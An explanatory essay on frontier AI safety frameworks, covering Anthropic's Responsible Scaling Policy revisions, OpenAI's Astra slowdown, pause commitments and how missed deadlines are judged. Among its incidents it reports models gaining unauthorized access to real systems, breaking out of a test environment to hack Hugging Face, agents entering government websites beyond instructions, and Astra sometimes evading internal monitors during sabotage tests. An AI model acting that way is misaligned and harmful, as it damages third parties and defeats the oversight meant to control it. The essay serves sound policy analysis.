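# How public safety commitments change the way later AI lab failures are interpreted

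## What AI labs have promised, and what counts as failing

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety promises. They name the dangerous abilities they will test a new model for, the protections they will put in place and, in some cases, the things they will not do. Nearly all of these promises were voluntary at first. When a model breaks into a computer system, a test runs late or a company rewrites its policy, outsiders compare what happened with what the company promised. Observers disagree about whether that comparison makes companies more careful or only more guarded, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the promises were.

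### How a safety framework works

Most of the promises that matter here appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

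Most of the rules in these documents require the company to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background create or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic must apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include tighter control over access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and real-time monitoring for misuse.

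An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that was still far from the threshold with the ordinary ASL-2 protections. The company could release a model past the threshold only with ASL-3 protections in place and after a follow-up test confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with the general pledge behind the rule, which is that the company will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

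That pledge had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax it under stated conditions. In the 2023 edition, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up recklessly. The second edition widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to pause as unconditional.

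It has also proved hard to tell when the condition in an if-then commitment has been met. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to some models in May 2025 as a precaution, and Anthropic (2026) concedes that it often could not tell whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. This makes compliance hard for outsiders to judge, because whether a company has kept an if-then promise depends partly on its own staff's judgement.

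### The promises so far

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, each promising to publish its own framework. Williams and Freund, writing in early 2026, counted eleven companies that had adopted frameworks after Anthropic. By then legislators had begun to turn the practice into law, as California did with SB 53.

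The texts have changed over time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine editions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Some of the changes were large, and others corrected a definition that readers had found ambiguous. Much of this is ordinary iteration, in which a company corrects its policies, tests and safeguards as it learns what works.

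On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since an April revision, the policy had explicitly stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when no rule requires it to.

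### Commitments, goals and recommendations

Sentences in a safety framework vary in how tightly they bind the company, and some hardly bind it at all. A commitment is a public statement, on which others may rely, that the company will or will not do a specific thing. Where no statute applies, "binding" means only that the company has left itself no room to decline. Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is binding in this sense. The report is a public assessment of the overall catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models.

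Goals are weaker. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One is to have, by January 1, 2027, a system that investigates attempted misuse of Anthropic's models with little or no human involvement. The company hopes each date will work as a forcing function, meaning that it will push the company to act because missing a public goal would be embarrassing or damaging.

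Recommendations for the whole industry bind any one company even less. Anthropic's current policy has a table that lists the company's own plans beside its industry-wide recommendations. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel biological weapons, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry goes further and would probably require security good enough to stop well-resourced thieves from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of its recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would therefore be inaccurate to report that Anthropic had promised the higher level of security.

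The division between the columns is not always clear, however. In the row for automated research, which concerns AI speeding up AI development, Anthropic introduces its own plans with "We will", but several of the items it lists also appear in the Roadmap, whose contents it elsewhere calls "not hard commitments". If Anthropic falls behind on one of those items, a critic can accurately quote the first phrase and a defender the second.

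*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic told prospective investors it had determined, based on what it expects from future models, that the automated-research threshold was met. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Investors are a fairly new audience for these documents compared with staff, whom Anthropic puts first in the Roadmap because many of the goals need several departments to work together and a public date helps bring that about. The company also wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practice is heading. Regulators read the frameworks as models for rules. Safety researchers tend to read them most literally, and have at times been encouraged to. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recalled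 Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. These groups want different things from the same text, and a change that reassures a customer may alarm a researcher who relied on the old wording when taking a job or giving advice.

### Five events that headlines run together

News reports tend to use the phrase "broken safety promise" for very different events. At least five kinds need separate names, because each gives observers different grounds for blame.

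An accident falls outside a company's promises if the company had not specifically undertaken to prevent the harm. Whether an accident fits this description can depend on which of the company's documents is consulted. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time had no threshold for hacking, but Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, and lists cyber offense and loss of control among the risks it assesses under that framework.

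A company misses a target when it fails to reach a goal that it never presented as a commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, due October 1, 2026, to keep Claude's training in line with the published document that describes Claude's intended character. Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It had met several parts, but it had stress-tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had stopped routinely running a promised check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. By contrast, when Anthropic moved a security project's deadline from May 15 to September 30, it announced the change on May 5, ten days before the original deadline.

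A lapse is an accidental or deliberate failure to meet a commitment that is still in force. Anthropic's overdue tests in 2024, described below, were a small lapse.

In a revision, the company announces a change to the text before acting against it. The biggest so far is Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported as a dropped pledge. Whether a company has announced a change can be unclear. In March 2025, Anthropic gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a place where few people would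 look. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change, but that a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did discuss it.

Concealment is the deliberate hiding of a failure, as when a lab runs a test late and records the earlier date. Redaction can come close to concealment, but it differs in that a company may say openly that it has left something out. Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 put the recent speed-up in AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", and 2 is the figure that matters for the automated-research threshold. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public text understated the acceleration. The public statement was true but gave readers little idea how close the company was to the threshold.

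### Two labs, three days late

Suppose two labs each have to test their newest model for dangerous abilities, and both finish three days late with reassuring results. Only Lab A had made its deadline public.

An observer should conclude very little about the danger from either model. Three days is roughly 3 percent of a three-month testing interval, and the delay could do harm only if a model had crossed a threshold in the meantime and lacked the safeguard. The observer has more evidence about Lab A than about Lab B, because anyone can check the dates and see Lab A's delay, while outsiders can't distinguish a three-day delay at Lab B from a three-month delay or from no test at all.

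In an example with invented numbers, a fair-minded observer starts out thinking each lab is as likely to be careless as careful, and believes that careless labs miss a given deadline 60 percent of the time and careful ones 20 percent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, Lab A's lateness triples the odds that it is careless, from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75 percent. Lab B behaved identically but did not publish its deadline, so the observer's estimate for it stays at 50 percent.

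But the decision to publish a deadline is also evidence of how careful a lab is. If 60 percent of careful labs publish deadlines and only 30 percent of careless ones do, publication halves the odds that Lab A is careless, to 1.5:1, or 60 percent. Lab B's decision not to publish raises its odds to 1.75:1, or about 64 percent, so Lab B now looks slightly worse. But if careless labs publish just as readily, because a deadline makes good publicity, the probabilities return to 75 percent for Lab A and 50 percent for Lab B.

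If Lab B's delay leaks, it should count as evidence of carelessness just as Lab A's did. The observer could still fairly say that only Lab A had broken a promise, because Lab B had not made one.

Anthropic has been in Lab A's position. In October 2024, after first reviewing its own compliance, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ran out. It said its teams had used the extra time to get better at drawing out what the model could do. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. This explanation is plausible and Anthropic volunteered the facts, although a critic could say that it missed a deadline and then doubled it.

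The same disclosure listed three other shortfalls. One bears more directly on risk than the three-day delay, though the delay is much easier to put in a headline. In some tests, Anthropic had not used basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that a serious underestimate was unlikely and that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own conduct.

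People draw four different conclusions from cases like this one. Some think promises discourage correction, because a lab that admits a slip or fixes a bad rule is penalized while a silent lab is not. Others think promises make labs more rigorous, because a public deadline gets them to do work they would otherwise put off. A third group thinks a lab that breaks a promise must lose credibility, or nobody would have reason to rely on its next one. A fourth thinks promises are too weak to matter, because a lab can miss or rewrite them and carry on much as before.

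## The view that commitments punish correction and distort risk assessment

The fullest argument that promises discourage correction comes from Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its safety policy, released in February 2026. He explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the new policy.

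Karnofsky saw the 2023 policy as a first version and expected the company to keep changing it. Instead, he writes, people came to treat it as a "sacred cow", and many saw any loosening as dishonorable in itself. If he had foreseen that, he would have pushed for a very different and far less ambitious first version.

He also has a wider worry that if every change to a safety policy looks like a betrayal, the people who run it will become afraid to admit mistakes and slow to fix what isn't working. He wants outsiders to scrutinize revisions by asking whether the new rule is better than the old one, without presuming that the change itself is bad. He would keep some friction in the process, writing that "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," but the rewrite he began pushing for in February 2025 took a year.

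The changelog in Anthropic's current policy gives this view some support. The company revised the policy four times between September 2023 and February 2026, counting the rewrite, and another four times in the next four and a half months. A less binding text may well be easier to correct, although any new document needs more fixing in its first months.

Karnofsky also doubts that anyone can write good rigid rules for AI years ahead. A firm promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it guessed right about the future, but a wrong guess can leave it struggling to do the right thing while the staff who care most about safety spend their time on compliance. He suspects that something like this happened with security. Anthropic's old policy focused attention on preventing the theft of model weights, and the company worked hard on limiting how fast data can leave its systems.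 He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

### How a pause rule puts pressure on a threshold decision

Karnofsky's more serious charge, about Anthropic's judgment of its own models, rests on the company's old promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready in time. The next thresholds covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic had left most of the matching safeguards undefined, but people generally took them to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers.

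Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be much the same. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers its standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most capable attackers "currently not possible" to meet.

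Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had reached the same conclusion earlier. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that he had repeatedly said security against states was unachievable, and that Anthropic would have to either ruin itself or drastically change the commitment. By his account, nearly every Anthropic employee he spoke to dismissed the point. His agreement carries some weight because he is otherwise a sharp critic of the company and regards the rewrite as a broken promise.

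Anyone deciding whether a model had crossed one of these thresholds therefore knew that a yes would force Anthropic to stop or slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from that. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, since either finding would avoid a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wishes it had not been there.

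An earlier change had made risk assessments easier to distort. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make a case, from all the evidence, that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Those are good reasons, but a case that rests on judgment is easier to bias than a test score.

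A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the pressure could work without any dishonesty. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed when it has not been costs a lab K, and that failing to declare a real crossing costs it L. The lab puts the probability that its model has crossed at p. Declaring then has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, and not declaring has an expected cost of pL. The lab does better to declare when pL is greater than (1 − p)K, which is the same as saying:

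p > K/(K + L)

Suppose L is 4. If a declaration only means adding some filters and paperwork, K might be 1, and the lab declares once p passes 1/5, or 20 percent. If a declaration means a pause, K might be 16, and the cutoff rises to 16/20, or 80 percent. If the same test results lead both labs to think there is a 50 percent chance that the model has crossed, the lab that would only add filters and paperwork announces a crossing, and the lab that would have to pause announces that there has been none.

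Readers of the announcement are worse off in the second case. With a 20 percent cutoff, "not crossed" means the lab thinks it fairly unlikely that the model has crossed the threshold, but with an 80 percent cutoff, the lab can say "not crossed" even when it believes the model probably has.

This arithmetic makes the pause rule look better than it is, because it counts the cost of a declaration only when the declaration is mistaken. A pause costs a company revenue and position even when the danger is real. If the lab loses K either way, it gains by declaring only when p is greater than K/L. That threshold is 25 percent when K is 1, and no probability is high enough when K is 16.

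The result also depends on how much of the public's loss the lab counts as its own. In the original version of the example, raising L from 4 to 64 brings the cutoff back down to 20 percent even with K at 16. Anthropic's written rule also favored a low cutoff. From October 2024, the company had to show that a model was far from the threshold, and doubt was supposed to count in favor of stronger safeguards. Karnofsky feared that a rule like this would not hold up once the consequences of a yes became serious enough for the lab.

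### The grey zone

These problems matter mostly because tests don't give clear answers. Karnofsky uses "grey zone" for the situation in which a company can no longer show that the risk from a model is low, but cannot show that it is high either. He now thinks it was a mistake to picture a single line when he helped design the first frameworks. He had imagined that companies would reach this line early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, and late enough that their evidence could persuade governments to act.

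Anthropic's experience with biology changed his mind. More than nine months after turning on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and after much further work, including a large randomized trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. More testing may not settle such questions, because Anthropic notes that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

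A pause in the grey zone would be expensive and might persuade nobody. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. In the example's terms, K is very high and p stays somewhere in the middle, where the choice of cutoff matters most.

Two of Anthropic's decisions fit this account up to a point. When it applied the ASL-3 safeguards despite its doubts, it could build them at a reasonable cost. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It conceded that confidently ruling out this capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

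So Anthropic was unsure both times but decided in opposite directions. The second decision is a poor example of fear of a pause, though, because crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. That is presumably much less of a burden than stopping work, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. It may simply have believed that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to cross the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a harsher view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought Anthropic already seemed to be deciding mostly by whether it found its own arguments reasonable, and that if so, it was better to admit this openly.

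### The letter of a rule and the case for Risk Reports

People who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow it in a way that defeats its purpose. Karnofsky calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but it decided against this because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

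This kind of maneuver can be hard to distinguish from ordinary iteration. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its protections, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) than through theft. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic activated it. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping technically skilled employees with authorized access to the weights would have been unrealistic in the time available.

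The rewritten policy is meant to relieve the pressure by separating how dangerous a model is from what the company must do about it. Under the old policy, staff writing a safety assessment had to show either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards met the requirement, because any other conclusion would have implied a pause. In a Risk Report, they are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky expects people to find that easier to do honestly when particular answers don't carry excessive consequences. A lab that thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has crossed the threshold can publish that estimate instead of a yes or no.

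The February 2026 policy requires Anthropic to assess in these reports the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds fairly little to the risk from rival models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

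Events since then provide a first, rough test of Karnofsky's theory. If fear of a pause was discouraging declarations, Anthropic should have found it easier to declare a threshold crossed once the pause rule was gone. It did declare the automated-research threshold met in its November 2026 filing, but models had improved a great deal by then, so it might have done the same under the old rules. Anthropic also remained somewhat reticent after the change, leaving the speed-up figure in its August Risk Report vague even though no pause depended on it.

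The threshold was still hard to define after Anthropic dropped the pause. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing because of other obstacles. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Some of the trouble with the old threshold decisions must therefore have come from the concepts themselves, and a company under no pressure would have struggled with them too.

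Karnofsky's caution about promises has also affected the new policy. Anthropic wants outside experts to review its Risk Reports regularly, and it was already arranging a review of the first one when the policy came out. Yet it committed to such reviews only for extremely capable models, and only if the public version of the report leaves out important information. Karnofsky explains that outside review is still experimental, and that the company is less likely to regret a commitment it makes later. He concedes that the threshold for requiring review should ideally be somewhat lower. Companies that respond to criticism by promising less than they intend to do may behave no worse, but outsiders have less to check their conduct against.

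### Objections

Several critics think this reasoning would excuse a company from almost any rule. Mowshowitz summarizes Karnofsky's case as saying that binding commitments are bad because a company might choose badly and regret it later, and remarks that everyone who doesn't want to be bound says this. Karnofsky does offer a limit. He thinks a company should be more willing to bind itself the more confident it is that a commitment will still be good when the time comes, and the new policy keeps some firm duties, including the ASL-3 protections. But the company itself decides how confident to be, and it has most reason to doubt the expensive rules, which are also the most likely to change what it does.

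In a comment on Karnofsky's post, the LessWrong user aysja accepted much of his description but drew the opposite lesson. If the prospect of a pause created pressure to misrepresent the risk, aysja argued, people should doubt whether Anthropic can govern itself at all. Aysja added that the company had responded by removing the consequence, while the conflict between commercial success and safety would grow as models became more powerful. Karnofsky replied that he had meant "psychological pressures", such as the ordinary reluctance to admit being wrong, and not pressure from executives. He did not think that feeling them was a sign of failed governance.

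That reply addresses the suggestion of misconduct, but it is less reassuring about accuracy. People often don't notice when wanting a particular answer has affected their judgment, and this applies to Karnofsky's own belief that Anthropic's calls were reasonable. The pressure may also have moved elsewhere. A Risk Report that described a model as highly dangerous could still alarm customers, investors and regulators, so K has fallen but is not zero.

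The evidence for the pressure is also thin. It comes mainly from one person, Karnofsky, who described what he felt and had spent a year campaigning for the change his account supports. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is the brother-in-law of its chief executive, as a commenter pointed out under another forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. On the other hand, his report that staff felt pushed to play down risks does not flatter the company. In its own announcement, Anthropic blamed ambiguous test results, an unfavorable political climate and requirements that no company could easily meet alone, and did not mention pressure on threshold decisions.

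Even if Risk Reports are more candid, people may pay less attention to them than to a pause. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. If Anthropic instead calls the risk unacceptably high in a report and then justifies releasing the model anyway, the report "will not trigger the same reaction", they write. Karnofsky would answer that a pause in the grey zone might not trigger it either. But readers know that a pause would hurt the company much more than a paragraph in a long document would, so they have reason to take a pause more seriously. Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

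Williams and Freund came to favor the rewrite after an initially negative reaction. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its pause commitment and honor it, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but invoke the escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its models added little to the overall danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

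## The view that commitments make labs more rigorous

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old pause rule put pressure on the company's judgment and made threshold decisions harder, but he also gives the most detailed account of a safety promise working as its designers hoped. He says the same policy got the company to build protections it would otherwise have left half-finished.

### How a promise creates pressure

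The argument goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that introduced the idea of a safety framework. METR argued that when a company writes down thresholds and the safeguards they require, it has to decide which protections matter most. The company's progress also comes to depend on those protections, because it can't go on building stronger models until they work.

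One of METR's examples concerns a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a company can't stop users from getting that help, it can't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't protect the model's weights from theft, it can't develop more models with the same ability. A company that wants to sell its next model then has a commercial reason to pay for better security. METR allowed for an escape clause, but a company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

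Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for help with the post, now describes the pressure more loosely and cites embarrassment, which the post does not mention. He writes that the pressure never depended on ironclad rules, and that companies work to avoid the embarrassment of lacking a safeguard they have said safe development requires.

If labs work hard on safeguards because they would otherwise have to stop, Anthropic weakened its own incentive when it dropped the pause rule in February 2026. If the fear of embarrassment is enough to motivate them, a published target with no penalty should work nearly as well as the pause rule did.

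### The safeguards of May 2025

Karnofsky's best example is the ASL-3 protections Anthropic switched on in May 2025 to stop novices from using Claude to produce chemical or biological weapons. The protections rely on classifiers, AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. He says Anthropic's researchers prioritized this work largely because the policy created pressure to make the models resistant to jailbreaks.

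Inventing good classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve Claude to customers, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and update them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided whom to exempt. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers under the same rules. The people doing all this worked in different departments and had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous.

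Karnofsky expects that without the policy, some of the people involved would have taken the work seriously and others would not. Protection would have been weak because so many parts had to go right. The policy gave these people a common goal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that might weaken the filters. Karnofsky concludes that Anthropic would not have reached its level of jailbreak resistance without something very much like the policy.

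Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mostly from coordination and less from embarrassment. In his account, everyone at the company knew that the goal was public and that leadership backed it, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. An internal memo might have achieved some of this, but executives can drop a memo quietly.

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering the information showed the company where its defenses were weakest. The report influenced later decisions too. When staff discussed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

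Staff could still make the change if they had a reason they were willing to publish. This is a much milder penalty than a pause, and it is better targeted because it mainly deters people whose reasons are poor. A pause is burdensome even when there is a good reason to go ahead.

Still, Karnofsky is unsure whether jailbreak resistance on these few topics deserved so much effort. Moderate resistance on a wider range of topics might have been more useful. A promise can make a company thorough about whatever it covers, even if other work turns out to matter more.

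The policy's effect on information security was more mixed. Karnofsky credits it with getting Anthropic to expand its security capacity more aggressively, but he has doubts, described earlier, about the focus on model weights and outgoing data. The ASL-3 security standard was also a poor target. Staff read it in two ways, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met the looser reading, which excluded sophisticated insiders, even without its limits on outgoing data, while the stricter reading was unachievable.

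### OpenAI's slowdown around GPT-6 Astra

Two slowdowns in 2026 provide a rough test of whether labs will hold back without having promised to. OpenAI slowed down in August, while its framework still required action. Anthropic slowed down in November, after it had given up its pause commitment.

OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

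By then OpenAI was already dealing with a separate problem that did not involve Astra. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe several stoppages, some of which began because of the break-in.

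| What stopped | When | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet | Immediately after the July break-in, resuming case by case | The break-in |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardening its systems after the break-in |
| Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From August 7 until each piece of work complied | The possible Critical rating |
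| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Stricter safety and security requirements for training |
| The release of Astra | Until September 3 | Safeguards for a Critical model |

We can therefore learn little about the framework from the two-week pause. Forlini reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical, but according to OpenAI's own pages, Astra work that already met the new controls could continue and only the rest had to wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only OpenAI's own staff are using it.

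The August 7 decision is better evidence that a promise can affect what a lab does. OpenAI acted within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the rating, and more than three weeks before confirming it. If labs were always tempted to find that a model had not crossed a costly threshold, OpenAI could easily have justified waiting for more tests. The rating also added to the measures that followed the break-in. OpenAI had already required monitoring of training and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

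But the delay was short, and OpenAI decided when to end it. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. The safeguards had improved by then. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts to get help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. The system card also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough under its own framework.

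Later that month OpenAI stopped again. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. OpenAI then withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Its stated concern was unauthorized behavior, not a new capability rating. Since OpenAI was willing to stop for reasons other than a capability rating, it might have slowed down in August even without the framework.

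### Anthropic's delay without a pause rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's 2023 policy. Six months after dropping that promise, Anthropic looked like a good example of what happens without one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to.

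Anthropic nonetheless delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the chief executive's explanation that the company's next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

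The company found its protections inadequate for the next model, so it waited, which is much like what the old rule was supposed to make it do. Evidently, a lab can hold back without a standing commitment to pause.

Public statements may still have had an effect. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, so starting the next big training run on schedule would have been awkward. But Amodei says he changed his mind over the summer, and that change may have led him both to write the essay and to delay the run.

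He also offers an explanation that doesn't require a promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy safety practices that help their rivals recruit. When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A lab can earn this sort of reputation through good conduct, whether or not it promised anything.

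A promise can make a lab's decisions more predictable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies, not only "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A regulator or a rival can't tell from Anthropic's November delay when the company would stop next time.

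People also disagree about how much the delay mattered. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both views could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead without slowing the whole field much.

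Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's steps than from a single pause. The company is experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. He estimates that if it kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks.

In April, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that he expected Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead whenever holding back was expensive, almost regardless of the risk. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, so the size of the cost matters in judging whether a pause meets his condition.

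He didn't say how long the pause would have to last or how much the lab would have to lose by it. The November delay is a borderline case because six weeks is a real loss in a close race, but Anthropic stopped only one stage of its work. Amodei has also made the broader claim that the company often sacrifices revenue for its mission. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he thought it sometimes did the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes did not.

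### Missing comparisons and inside witnesses

Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have prepared for May 2025 without its policy. The nearest comparison is with other labs, and it doesn't settle much. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached a threshold in its own framework. Both frameworks may have worked, or both companies' models may have become good enough at biology to worry their developers, who would have acted without a framework.

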